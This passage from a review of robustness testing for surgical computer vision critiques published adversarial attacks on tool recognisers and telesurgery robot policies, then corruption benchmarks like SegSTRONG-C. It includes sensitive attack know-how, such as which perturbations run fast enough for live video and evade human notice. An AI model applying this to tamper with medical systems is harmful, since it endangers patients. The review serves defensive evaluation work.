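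The published averages also measure the mean change in pixel values, whereas ε limits the largest change to any value. The mean can be much smaller than the largest change, because the attack may raise a value at one step and lower it at the next. The number of steps would have been more useful, because each step moves a value by at most one level. If a frame's label changes after three steps, no pixel value has changed by more than 3/255.

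Ding and Möller do not say whether their training and test frames came from different patients. If some patients appear in both sets, some of the 70 test frames may have had near-copies in the training set. The network would probably be more confident about those frames, and so harder to fool, than about frames from a new patient. They stopped training when accuracy on the training frames reached 99%, but do not report accuracy on the test frames.

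In a follow-up, *Robustness evaluation on different training state of a CNN model*, Ding and Möller (2022) found that the tool classifier became more robust as training progressed, especially for some tools. Attacking a half-trained network is therefore a poor way to test how robust the fully trained one will be.

Ding and Möller (2024), in *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Images with a Step-Adaptive Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method*, trained a ResNet-50 on single-tool frames from the first 40 Cholec80 videos and attacked 1,400 correctly classified frames from the other 40, which removes the doubt about patient overlap. To find the smallest change that alters a label, they compared seven rules for setting the step size, giving each up to 100 steps. Most of the rules shrink the step as the attack proceeds.

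When the starting step was 1 and any wrong tool counted as a success, all seven rules fooled the network on all 1,400 frames. However, 100 steps of that size allow a change of up to 100 grey levels, which anyone would see, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

The runs with smaller steps are more informative. If the step size is in grey levels, as it was in 2021, a starting step of 0.1 limits the total change to 10 levels and a starting step of 0.01 limits it to 1 level.

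| Starting step | Largest possible change | Frames on which all seven rules succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 levels | 1,400 of 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 10 levels | 751 of 1,400 (54%) |
| 0.01 | 1 level | 31 of 1,400 (2%) |

The attack success rate is therefore at least 54% at 10/255 and at least 2% at 1/255. The true rates are probably much higher, because a frame counts here only if every step-size rule succeeded, and some rules shrink the step so quickly that the attack stalls. In one frame that Ding and Möller present as difficult, a constant step of 0.01 changed the label after 86 steps, a total change of less than one grey level. They do not report whether the altered frames still fooled the network after being saved, which rounds pixel values to whole grey levels.

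An attack can also succeed by changing only a small part of the frame. In another example, the attack altered only the 100 most influential pixels at each step, and the network stopped recognizing the grasper after 1.2% of the image had changed.

All three studies used networks that must choose one tool. A recogniser like EndoNet gives each of seven tools a separate score, so an attacker can keep the clipper from being reported just by pushing its score below the threshold. That may be easier or harder than making a single-choice network prefer another tool, so none of these figures apply directly to such a system.

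### Whether it matters which pixels change

Cheng and colleagues, whose paper later appeared at a workshop of the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference, used attacks to investigate why triplet recognition works poorly. They fitted Rendezvous, a triplet model, with four different backbones. The backbone turns pixels into features, which other parts of the network use to name the instrument, verb and target. They then randomly picked 400 CholecT45 frames, each labelled with exactly one triplet, from one of the five official groups of videos.

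For each frame, they ranked the image's pixels by how strongly the model's output responded to them, using the gradient. They selected the most relevant quarter and searched for the smallest change to those pixels alone that would make the answer wrong. In symbols, they looked for

min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ = 0 outside the selected pixels,

where δ is the change, f(x + δ) is the triplet the model predicts and y is the correct one. They also ran the search on an equal share of pixels that the ranking considered irrelevant. A larger result means that the model is harder to fool.

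| Backbone | Triplet AP | Smallest change, relevant pixels | Smallest change, irrelevant pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.3 | 3.19 | 3.29 | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.3 | 2.61 | 2.65 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 2.52 | 2.60 | 3.2% |
| Swin-T | 20.4 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.6% |

They repeated the experiment with integrated gradients, another way of ranking pixels, which combines the gradients from a series of images between a blank one and the real one. The differences were then between 1.6% and 4.1%.

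Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs both core and spurious attributes to recognise triplets. Core attributes are part of the thing to be recognised, such as the tip of the instrument, while spurious attributes, such as background tissue, only tend to appear with it. Cheng and colleagues argue that the background can matter because a verb like "retract" is not an object that a model can find in the picture.

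The 400-frame experiment gives this conclusion little support. If the model depended mainly on the pixels ranked as relevant, an attack on those should need a much smaller change, but it needed only a few percent less. The difference is in the same direction in all eight comparisons, so it is probably real, but it is too small to establish which pixels matter. The model may use information from the whole frame, the rankings may be poor, or any quarter of a frame may contain enough pixel values for tiny changes to add up.

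More importantly, the experiment sorts pixels by how the model responds to them, not by what they show, so a "relevant" pixel can be in the background and an "irrelevant" one on the grasper. The claim about core and spurious attributes rests on heatmaps and on individual frames in which Cheng and colleagues marked the instrument and target by hand. ResNet-18 was the hardest to fool in one of these frames and DenseNet-121 in another, and in both cases the hardest model to fool also responded to pixels away from the marked objects. A few frames can suggest the claim but not confirm it. A better test would mark the instrument and target in all 400 frames and compare attacks inside the marked areas with attacks outside them.

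Their other conclusion, that better features make a model both more accurate and more robust, rests on the four backbones ranking in the same order for triplet AP and for resistance to attack. The scoring alone could produce this order. Cheng and colleagues do not say that the models classified the 400 frames correctly before the attack, and the smallest change needed to make a model wrong is zero if it is already wrong. If three models all needed a change of 4 on every frame they got right, and had hypothetical accuracies of 80%, 63% and 44%, their averages would be 3.20, 2.52 and 1.76, which almost match the figures for DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and Swin-T. Differences in accuracy alone could therefore account for the results.

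The differences in AP are also small compared with the variation across the five test groups. DenseNet-121 leads ResNet-18 by two points, while the two models' standard deviations are 2.9 and 2.3 points. Cheng and colleagues do not report this variation for the attack results. They also do not name the norm, the rule that combines the changes to all the pixels into one number, so readers cannot convert 3.19 into a perturbation budget.

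In *GUARDIAN*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) attacked surgical action recognition mainly to test a defence, and reported an improvement in triplet predictions from 8% to 23.58%.

### Attacks on a robot's movements

A wrong label can cause harm only if someone acts on it. A robot policy is a network that turns a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints directly into the next movement, without producing a label first. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, as the first study of attacks on such policies in surgery. Hospitals do not yet use these policies.

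Concern about deliberate attacks comes partly from telesurgery, in which the surgeon and the patient are in different places. In 2001, a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line. Recent operations have used commercial 5G and fibre networks, where an attacker has more opportunity to reach the video in transit.

Jin and colleagues had a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot perform two tasks on soft artificial tissue. In debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound, the robot had to pick up a piece of foam and drop it in a container. In suturing, it had to push a needle through a raised wound. An experienced operator demonstrated the tasks 80 and 100 times, and the team trained three policies on the recordings: ACT, Diffusion Policy and π₀. A mounted camera viewed the scene from outside, and its images were 224 by 224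 pixels. A laparoscope would have moved during the task and shown a much closer view.

The team assumed an attacker who has the policy's weights and can alter the images but can't send commands to the robot. They tried a universal perturbation, PGD recalculated for every image, and their own temporal photometric attack, in which the attacker trains a small network in advance to produce changes that resemble a shift in brightness or contrast. The table shows how often the robot completed the task when the attacker aimed only to disrupt the task, with ten trials for each of the three policies.

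| Change to the images | Debridement | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Random noise | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Universal perturbation | 11 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| PGD | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Photometric attack | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Ten trials are too few to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 70%, so small differences between policies may be due to chance. The main result does not depend on them. The robot never succeeded in 120 trials under PGD and the photometric attack, so its true success rate under these attacks is unlikely to be above about 3%. Random noise had little effect, even though it altered the images about as much as PGD did by a standard measure of similarity. Jin and colleagues do not state the budget for PGD or the universal perturbation, so readers cannot compare it with the 4/255 common in tests of classifiers.

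They ran 620 trials and report that attacks reduced success by an average of 61%. This figure is in percentage points, as success fell from 72% without an attack to 11% with one, a relative drop of about 84%. The results include both the disruptive attacks and the steering attacks described below.

The paper's text reports an average drop of 67% for π₀ under disruptive attacks, which must be a mistake. The results in the tables give an average drop of 57 points, and a drop of 67 points would be impossible because π₀ completed only 60% of its trials without any attack. The overall figure of 61 agrees with the tables.

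Jin and colleagues also tried to steer the robot by making one joint of the arm turn further in a chosen direction. They measured the shift as a percentage of the movement the joint would otherwise have made. The largest average shift was 4.6%, for the photometric attack on ACT during debridement. In suturing, where the tissue resists the needle, the average shift never exceeded 0.7%. PGD shifted the joint slightly the wrong way in four of six cases. They report no figure for random noise, so shifts of a few tenths of a percent may be ordinary variation.

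The steering attacks nevertheless mostly just made the robot fail its task, which it completed in only 23 of 180 trials. Jin and colleagues argue that small shifts accumulate, because each movement changes the camera's next image and so affects the next movement. This is plausible, and they illustrate it with sequences of photographs, but they do not report how far the steered arm ended up from its normal path. Their claim that an attacker can turn small actions into "large unsafe actions" is therefore less well supported than their claim about disruption.

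The attacks were less reliable when the attacker lacked the target's weights. A universal perturbation built on ACT transferred poorly to π₀. The photometric attack did transfer from ACT to π₀ when the aim was disruption, but an attack built for debridement had limited effect on suturing. Many developers now publish their policies' weights, which removes this difficulty for attackers.

The results are weak evidence of how a tool recogniser would perform under attack. Mislabelling one frame does not change the next, so a recogniser's errors do not build up as a robot's do. The fixed camera may also have made the universal perturbation more effective, because the background did not move relative to it.

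### What changes when frames arrive as video

The tests on Cholec80 and CholecT45 attacked frames one at a time. A working system can combine evidence from several frames, and an attacker has to keep up with the video without causing visible flicker.

**Temporal smoothing** means using neighbouring frames to correct a doubtful label. A simple version reports a tool only if the network detects it in at least three of the last five frames. Many systems use more elaborate versions. Wang and colleagues stabilised their tool recogniser with a hidden Markov model, which assigns lower probabilities to some label changes than to others. *HTT-Net* (2026) describes a phase recogniser that suppresses unreliable phase changes.

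How much smoothing helps against an attack depends on whether the errors are isolated or clustered. The table shows how often an attack would change the majority label of five frames.

| Attack success on a single frame | Errors independent | All five frames fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 40% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

Smoothing is a good defence only against a weak attack with scattered errors. Against a strong attack it can lower accuracy, because it replaces the few correct predictions that remain. Errors under attack will probably cluster, since neighbouring frames look alike and a universal perturbation is identical in all of them. Testers therefore have to attack whole clips and score the final output, because they can't calculate the robustness of a smoothed system from its accuracy on single frames.

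The rule for raising an alarm matters just as much. Suppose the clipper is visible for ten frames, and the attack hides it in each frame with a probability of 55%. If a single detection is enough to report the clipper, the attack has to succeed in all ten frames. The probability of this is about 0.25% if the errors are independent, and 55% if the attack always succeeds or fails in all ten frames together. The same rule makes false alarms easy to cause. If an attack can make a clipper falsely appear in each frame with a probability of 10%, it will cause at least one false detection in ten independent frames 65% of the time. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether a hospital is more concerned about missed tools or false alarms.

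Many video models also carry information forward from earlier frames. An attack on a few frames might therefore affect the labels of later, unaltered frames, or clean frames might help the model recover. Testers could examine this by attacking only some of the frames in a clip. In *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos*, Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026) used this design to test ordinary image degradation, but not deliberate attacks. They degraded half or all of the frames in each clip, and average accuracy was lower when they degraded all of them.

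Each frame of live video lasts 40 milliseconds, which limits which attacks can work. Jin and colleagues measured how long their attacks took and how similar consecutive frames remained, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Attack | Time per image | Similarity of consecutive frames |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 0.1 ms | 0.987–0.993 |
| Photometric attack | 4–20 ms | 0.986–0.994 |
| PGD on ACT | 84–111 ms | 0.934–0.961 |
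| PGD on π₀ and Diffusion Policy | 3.1–5.3 s | 0.897–0.991 |

The universal perturbation and the photometric attack would be fast enough to run between frames, but PGD would not. These times depend on the computer, the size of the network and the number of steps, so PGD might be faster on a small tool recogniser. If the recogniser read one frame a second from its own copy of the video, even an attack as slow as the one on ACT would easily finish in time.

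The delay can reveal the attack. In an informal experiment, nine students from the laboratory watched recordings of the robot under disruptive attacks and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took 1.8 seconds on average to notice PGD, which visibly slowed the video, but 5.2 seconds for the photometric attack and 6.3 for the universal perturbation. By the time they noticed, the robot's gripper had strayed from its normal path by 12 to 43 millimetres, depending on the attack.

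Detection in an operating room may be slower or faster than those times suggest. The students knew to look for anomalies, which a busy surgeon would not be doing, but a surgeon knows much better how an operation should look. Jin and colleagues also do not mention any unaltered recordings for comparison, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The students tended to notice the universal and photometric attacks only after the gripper had drifted or missed its target. An attack on a tool recogniser would produce no strange movement to notice, only a wrong or missing label.

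**Consistency between frames** affects whether a person sees the change. PGD calculates a new pattern for each image, so the patterns can flicker even if each one is invisible in a still image. The lower similarity scores for PGD fit this explanation. A universal perturbation does not flicker, but it stays fixed on the screen while the laparoscope moves, like dirt on a lens. The Berkeley experiment could not reveal this problem because its camera did not move.

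The photometric attack changes the image much more than the other attacks do, with similarity to the original as low as 0.68, compared with at least 0.90 for PGD and the universal perturbation. The photometric attack might still be the hardest to notice in keyhole surgery, where the light comes from the laparoscope and brightness changes whenever the camera moves. Nobody appears to have tested this with surgeons. A test that limits changes to 4/255 would not include such an attack.

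Video systems usually compress the picture too, which can remove faint patterns. Jin and colleagues compressed the ACT policy's input images as JPEGs during debridement. Successes out of ten rose from six to eight under the universal perturbation and from zero to three under PGD, but stayed at zero under the photometric attack. JPEG compresses each picture separately, while video formats also reuse parts of earlier frames, so the effect on a real video feed could differ. Testers should attack the video in the format that reaches the recogniser.

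Overall accuracy can hide a successful attack on video. *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* (2025) evaluates phase recognition by accuracy across all frames, average accuracy per video, and precision, recall and overlap for each phase. If an attacker made the recogniser miss a two-minute "clipping and cutting" phase in an operation of average length, only about 5% of the frames would be wrong. An otherwise perfect recogniser would still have about 95% accuracy for that operation, but zero recall for the phase that most needs watching.

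### What nobody seems to have tested

We found no published attacks from 2025 or 2026 on surgical phase recognition or on surgical vision-language models, which match video clips with written descriptions, although some may exist. Rashid and colleagues tested three of these vision-language models, but only under ordinary degradation.

Such attacks might come from research on general video models. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) presents a universal attack on SAM2, a general model that marks the outlines of objects in images and video. Other researchers have adapted SAM2 to surgical video as Surgical SAM 2. The adapted model may have the same weakness, since the medical classifiers that Minagi and colleagues attacked kept weaknesses from their earlier training on everyday photographs. Running the attack on surgical video would test this.

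The table lists tests that would bear directly on the threat model for a tool recogniser, with the closest published evidence from surgery.

| Missing test | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|
| Transfer attack on a tool recogniser, using a substitute network | transfer between two robot policies |
| Universal perturbation on video from a moving laparoscope | the same attack with a fixed camera |
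| Attack on a recogniser that smooths its labels over time | attacks on single frames |
| Attack on video from a hospital that supplied no training data | attacks on Cholec80 and CholecT45, both from Strasbourg |
| Surgeons judging whether altered video looks genuine | nine students watching a robot |

The transfer attack should come first because it matches the most plausible attacker in the threat model and is one of the easiest to run. Cholec80 is available to researchers on request, and a team can train the substitute on some of its operations and the target on others. As with still images, the team should try several substitutes.

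## Testing under smoke, blood, poor light and new hospitals

A tool recogniser will probably have to process smoky images on its first day of use, even if it is never attacked. Attack tests can't predict how well it will perform under ordinary changes like this, so testers need separate tests for them. They can alter clean images in software, recreate the conditions in front of a real camera, or collect images from other hospitals.

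| Test | What testers control | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated corruption | the type and strength of the change, on any image they own | how a real camera responds |
| Staged corruption | the type of change, in a real scene | anything the laboratory didn't stage |
| Images from another hospital | very little | the reason for a lower score |

Simulating poor conditions takes little effort, but the resulting test can be too easy. Software can darken a frame by halving every pixel value. If a patch of metal has an average value of 120, with random noise of about 4 either way, the halved version has an average of 60 and noise of about 2. A camera working in half the light might also record 60, but its noise could still be close to 4, because some of it comes from the sensor and doesn't shrink with the light. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the usual simulated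 test sets in *SegSTRONG-C*, and add that cameras become more sensitive in poor light, which brings more noise.

Comparing smoky frames with clear ones from real operations mixes the effect of smoke with the effects of which tool is in use and where it is. Smoke appears when an energised tool burns tissue, so smoky frames tend to show particular tools close to the tissue. A recogniser might even have learned to associate smoke with the hook, and would then do well on hooks in smoky frames without recognising the tool itself.

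Ding and colleagues used CholecTrack20, a set of real gallbladder surgery videos, to test a network that draws a box around each tool. Its mean average precision was 0.761 on all test frames, 0.738 on frames with smoke and 0.736 on frames with bleeding. They say the drop was small because the training videos already contained smoke and blood. That is plausible, but the tools in smoky frames may also have been easier to find.

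### The same movements in five conditions

SegSTRONG-C was a competition in the 2024 edition of EndoVis, a yearly set of contests in endoscopic image analysis. Its organisers, mostly at Johns Hopkins University, separated smoke from surgical activity by using a robot that can repeat its movements.

1. An operator steered two arms of a da Vinci surgical robot through free space in front of animal tissue, while the team recorded the robot's movements.
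2. The robot replayed each movement against a plain black background. Software outlined the tools in these frames, and people checked and corrected the outlines.
3. The robot replayed the movement again over ordinary tissue, to produce clean frames.
4. It then repeated the movement with one thing changed each time: different tissue, fog from a fog machine, fake blood, or a dimmer camera light.

The tools are in the same place in every version, so the outlines from the black background also fit the others. The labels for dark frames are therefore as reliable as those for clean ones. A person could not label the dark frames this reliably by hand. The outlines also include any part of a tool covered by blood.

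The team made 17 30-second recordings with two cameras at ten frames a second. Contestants could train only on the clean versions of 11 recordings. They got three more, in clean and changed-tissue versions, for choosing their settings. The organisers kept the last three for the test. The task was to mark every pixel that belongs to a tool, without naming the tool.

The organisers first tested networks of their own, training each one five times. The table gives the average Dice score for six of them.

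| Network | Clean | Changed tissue | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| nnUNet | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Mask2Former | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SegFormer | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SETR | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A hospital could not have chosen the right network from the clean scores. UNet++ and nnUNet differ by less than 0.001 on clean frames but by 0.18 under blood. SegFormer ranks second from last on clean frames and first in low light. New tissue lowered each network's score by only 0.02 to 0.04, while low light lowered it by 0.14 to 0.29.

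The networks also failed in different ways under each condition. In smoke, they sometimes marked white haze as a tool. Under blood, they missed the covered parts of tools, and in low light they made both kinds of error. A system that warns about tools near an artery would give false alarms in smoke and fail to warn under blood, though the Dice scores might be equal.

Dice measures overlap in area, so it can look acceptable even when the edges are poor. The organisers therefore also measured how much of the predicted and true outlines lay within five pixels of each other. For UNet++, this score fell from 0.98 on clean frames to 0.67 in low light, a bigger fall than for Dice. The outline score is the more relevant measure for keeping a robot arm clear of an obstacle.

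These are still laboratory scenes in which the tools never touched the tissue, so nothing bled, charred or folded over them. Fog from a machine also may not drift like smoke from burning tissue. Training each network five times shows how much the results vary with the random starting point, but not how much they would vary from one scene to the next, and there were only three test recordings.

### Unfamiliar frames or missing information

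A network can do badly in smoke because its training images contained no smoke, or because the smoke hides the tool. Training on smoky images would fix only the first problem. Ding and colleagues separated the two by retraining networks on frames from the difficult conditions and testing them again. If the score returns to its level on clean frames, the difficult frames must have contained the information the network needed.

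The table combines this experiment with one on augmentation, which means altering training images at random so that a network learns to ignore such changes. General augmentation varies things like colour, contrast and position. The customised augmentation added red ellipses for blood and cloud-like patterns for smoke, and reduced brightness and contrast.

| How the organisers trained UNet++ | Clean | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
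|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frames, no augmentation | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Clean frames, general augmentation | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Clean frames, general and customised augmentation | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Frames from all conditions | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Once trained on real examples of blood and smoke, UNet++ did nearly as well as on clean frames, so the tools were still visible and the network had only lacked such examples in training. Ding and colleagues conclude that low light both makes the frames unfamiliar and removes information. Training recovered 0.16 of the 0.19 that UNet++ had lost in low light, leaving a gap of 0.03, so unfamiliarity accounts for most of the damage even there.

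Mask2Former lost 0.22 in low light. Training it on dark frames alone recovered 0.12, and training it on all conditions recovered 0.17. The test frames were equally dark both times, so some of the loss that remained after training on dark frames alone came from a lack of varied training examples rather than from information missing in the test frames.

The number of extra training frames a network needs depends on the condition. For smoke, adding frames equal to 20% of the clean training set closed the performance gap, but blood required about 80%. Smoke frames also improved results under blood and in low light, so a developer who can stage only one condition should probably choose smoke.

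The third row of the table directly checks the simulations. For UNet++, artificial smoke produced about three quarters of the improvement that real examples did, and artificial darkness about two fifths. The red ellipses used to simulate blood produced almost none. They helped Mask2Former more, raising its score under blood from 0.75 to 0.84, about half the improvement from real examples. A team that tests only with red ellipses could easily conclude, wrongly, that its model can handle real blood.

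Network size made a negligible difference to robustness when the organisers tried UNet++ with backbones from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 and Mask2Former in several sizes. Starting from pretrained weights mattered much more. Without them, UNet++ fell to 0.81 under blood and 0.61 in low light, and Mask2Former could not learn the task at all. However, in attack tests, Bortsova and colleagues found that public pretrained weights can make a classifier easier for an outsider to attack. A developer who gives up pretraining for that reason may end up with a model that performs worse in blood or low light.

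Augmentation was also important on real surgical footage. On the CholecTrack20 frames that contain both blood and smoke, removing general augmentation lowered the box-drawing network's mean average precision from 0.74 to 0.50. On all test frames, the precision fell less, from 0.76 to 0.61.

### What the contestants achieved

Forty groups registered for SegSTRONG-C and ten submitted a working system. Two teams, ICVS-2AI and UBCRCL, averaged Dice scores of 0.930 and 0.929 across blood, smoke and low light. Ding and colleagues report a higher average of 0.9394 for the winners, but that figure combines the best score in each condition, taken from whichever of the two teams achieved it. The organisers' own UNet++, trained only on clean frames, averaged 0.86 with general augmentation and 0.91 with both general and customised augmentation.

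| System | Clean | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICVS-2AI | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| UBCRCL | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| SK | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| VSI | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Organisers' U-Net, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

UBCRCL added a depth estimate to each frame and trained with simulated fog, darkness and covered areas. ICVS-2AI took 1,496 clear and 220 smoky images from a private collection of keyhole surgery and trained a generative network to turn one kind into the other. It used the network to add realistic smoke to the clean training frames, then trained an nnUNet on both the clean and the smoky versions.

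ICVS-2AI did not simulate blood or low light, yet it scored 0.92 under blood and 0.91 in low light. Ding and colleagues suggest that the strong low-light result came from the model's overall capacity. That seems unlikely, because their own nnUNet has the same basic design and scored only 0.68 in low light and 0.75 under blood. ICVS-2AI's artificial smoke is a more likely explanation, since real smoke frames also improved results in the other conditions, though the two teams' training settings differed too.

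SK's result shows that simulating a condition does not guarantee good performance in it. The team simulated all three conditions, including low light, but its system still did worse in low light than the organisers' U-Net, which had only general augmentation. VSI's score fell by just 0.07 between clean frames and low light, one of the smallest drops in the contest, because its score on clean frames was already low. Reporting only the drop would make VSI look like one of the most robust systems.

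Each submission ran only once, so small differences between teams may be due to chance. The organisers treat these results as a source of ideas, not as proof, so they ran the controlled experiments on augmentation and size.

### A model that has to be shown the tool

Another way to cope with unfamiliar scenes is to use a model trained on a huge variety of images. In *Performance and Non-adversarial Robustness of the Segment Anything Model 2*, Shen, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested SAM2 on the three SegSTRONG-C test recordings without training it on surgical data. They marked five points on the tools and five points off them in the first frame, and the model tracked the tools through the remaining 299 frames.

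SAM2 had a Dice score of 0.91 on clean frames, 0.86 under blood, 0.87 in smoke and 0.44 in low light. Shen and colleagues describe this as competitive with, or better than, networks trained on surgical frames. But much of SAM2's advantage came from comparing it with a weak baseline, their own trained U-Net, which scored only 0.71 under blood and 0.66 in smoke. On the same recordings, the organisers' U-Net, trained with general augmentation, scored 0.79 under blood and 0.89 in smoke, and UNet++ scored 0.93 and 0.87.

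The ten points are a bigger problem, because Shen and colleagues took them from the correct outline. In an operation, they would have to come from a person or from another program that can already find the tools in smoke. Ding and colleagues later tested the successor, SAM3, with only a written description of the instruments. Its Dice score was 0.61 on clean frames and 0.002 in low light, compared with 0.90 and 0.58 when it received points. The results with a written description are the relevant ones for a recogniser that has to work unaided.

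Although Surgical SAM 2 was adapted to surgical video, it scored 0.81 on the clean frames, while the general SAM2 scored 0.89. Ding and colleagues suspect that the videos used for the adaptation differed too much from their own.

### New patients, new operations, new hospitals

Staged tests change one thing at a time, whereas a new hospital may change the camera, the instruments, the patients and the surgeons' habits at once. For an earlier competition, *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (ROBUST-MIS), Roß, Reinke and colleagues (2020) collected 10,040 frames from 30 bowel operations and tested the contestants' systems in three steps that gradually approached this situation. Ten teams entered the basic task of marking tool pixels.

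| Stage | Source of the test frames | Frames | Median Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the operations that supplied the training frames | 663 | 0.88 |
| 2 | the same types of operation on other patients | 514 | 0.87 |
| 3 | another type of operation, which the teams did not know in advance | 2,880 | 0.85 |

The decline is small, but all 30 operations took place at Heidelberg University Hospital and were filmed with the same model of camera. The new type of operation, removal of the sigmoid colon, overlaps with one of the types used for training, and Roß and colleagues warn that the drop could be larger for surgery elsewhere in the abdomen. The second stage covers only four operations, the two shortest of each type, which may have been easier than average.

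The paper's account of smoke is also inconsistent. The results section lists smoky frames among those on which the systems did poorly, but the discussion calls the best systems robust to smoke. Because the frames came from routine operations, the team could not test the systems on the same frames without smoke. Small, transparent, moving and crossing instruments were clearly difficult for the systems.

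In *Cross-dataset evaluation of a CNN-based approach for surgical tool detection*, Abdulbaki Alshirbaji, Jalal and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 40 Cholec80 videos to detect four tools, then tested it on five gynaecological operations recorded at another hospital. It detected the grasper reliably but failed on scissors. It also mistook a trocar, the tube through which instruments enter the abdomen, for an irrigator. If no similar trocar appears in Cholec80, the network could not have learned the difference from those videos.

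The team attributes the failure on scissors to a lack of training examples. But increasing the training set from 40 to 75 videos did not improve performance at the other hospital. More videos from Strasbourg mostly show the scissors already used there. Videos of a few operations at a third hospital might have helped more, though the team did not try that here.

Because the hospital and the type of operation changed together, it is unclear which of them reduced performance. A larger study by the same group separates the two. In *Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Surgical Tool Classification in Laparoscopic Videos*, Abdulbaki Alshirbaji, Jalal and colleagues (2022) tested networks trained on Cholec80 on two other collections. EndovisChole contains 24 gallbladder removals from two German hospitals, so the hospital changes but the type of operation doesn't. Gyna08 contains gynaecological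 operations, so both change. They also trained networks on between one and 70 Cholec80 videos, which shows how much extra data from one hospital can help.

One comparison, meant to show whether training on several hospitals helps, is harder to interpret because the test videos changed along with the training videos. One network was trained on EndovisChole and tested on Cholec80, while another was trained on 25 Cholec80 videos and tested on EndovisChole. The higher score could therefore be due to an easier test. It would be fairer to test both networks on videos from a hospital that was in neither training set.

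Differences in how often surgeons use each tool can also distort a cross-hospital score. The hook is visible in about 55% of Cholec80 frames but only 0.5% of Gyna08 frames. Suppose that, at both hospitals, a network finds 90% of hooks and wrongly reports a hook in 5% of the frames without one. Its precision would be 96% on Cholec80 and 8% on Gyna08, even though it recognises hooks equally well in both. Average precision would fall too. Testers should also report recall and the false alarm rate, because neither depends on how common the tool is.

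The best-known example of such a problem comes from chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH and Indiana. Adding a second hospital to the training set had therefore given the network a new shortcut, which was to use the source of an X-ray to predict pneumonia. Networks could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and guessing "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai patient would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

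This old result still applies to anyone who pools surgical videos. If one hospital supplies most of the operations with clippers, a network can learn to treat that hospital's picture quality as a sign of a clipper.

### An average case or a worst case

For small still images, researchers can use ready-made sets of simulated corruptions. MedMNIST-C, which Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig released in 2024, applies them to the 12 two-dimensional MedMNIST collections at five levels of severity. The corruptions suit the type of image, so a tissue slide does not get the same faults as an X-ray. Fixed levels make networks easy to compare, but a hospital's images won't be spread evenly across them.

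Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, a paper from July 2026, use random changes instead. They define the probabilistic robustness of an image x with correct label y as

R(x, γ) = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y ],

where f is the classifier and δ is a random change no larger than γ. In practice, testers draw many random changes and count how often the answer stays correct. A worst-case test looks for the single change within the same limit that does the most damage.

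Suppose testers can alter an X-ray's brightness in 100 equally likely ways, and a classifier is correct on 99 of the altered versions for one patient and 60 for another. The probabilistic robustness is 0.99 for the first image and 0.60 for the second, but a worst-case test records both as failures. Probabilistic robustness is more informative about ordinary variation. It is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because the dishonest dermatologist will look for a version that fails and submit it.

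Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on the tissue slides in PathMNIST, using six corruptions of their own. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77% under changes in colour saturation, 66% when the image was out of focus and 40% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images and clearly better on out-of-focus ones, but no better under motion blur or changes in saturation.

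They argue that this measure is more practical than a worst-case one. That is probably true for blur and poor focus if the random changes resemble those in the hospital, but the paper does not state how strong its six corruptions were. The average-case score also depends on how often each condition occurs. If a recogniser is right on 95% of clear frames and 60% of smoky ones, its overall accuracy is 93% when 5% of frames are smoky and 84.5% when 30% are. A hospital should therefore recalculate the score for its own mixture of conditions.

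An average over images also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A score of 77% might mean that every slide fails about 23% of the time, or that 23% of slides always fail. Rescanning would often help in the first case but never in the second.

### Errors that flatter a result

Splitting the data by frame instead of by patient is probably the easiest mistake to make with video. If a random half of Cholec80's one-per-second frames goes into the training set, about 94% of the test frames will have a training frame from the same operation within two seconds. To label those test frames correctly, the network only needs to have memorized a nearly identical training frame.

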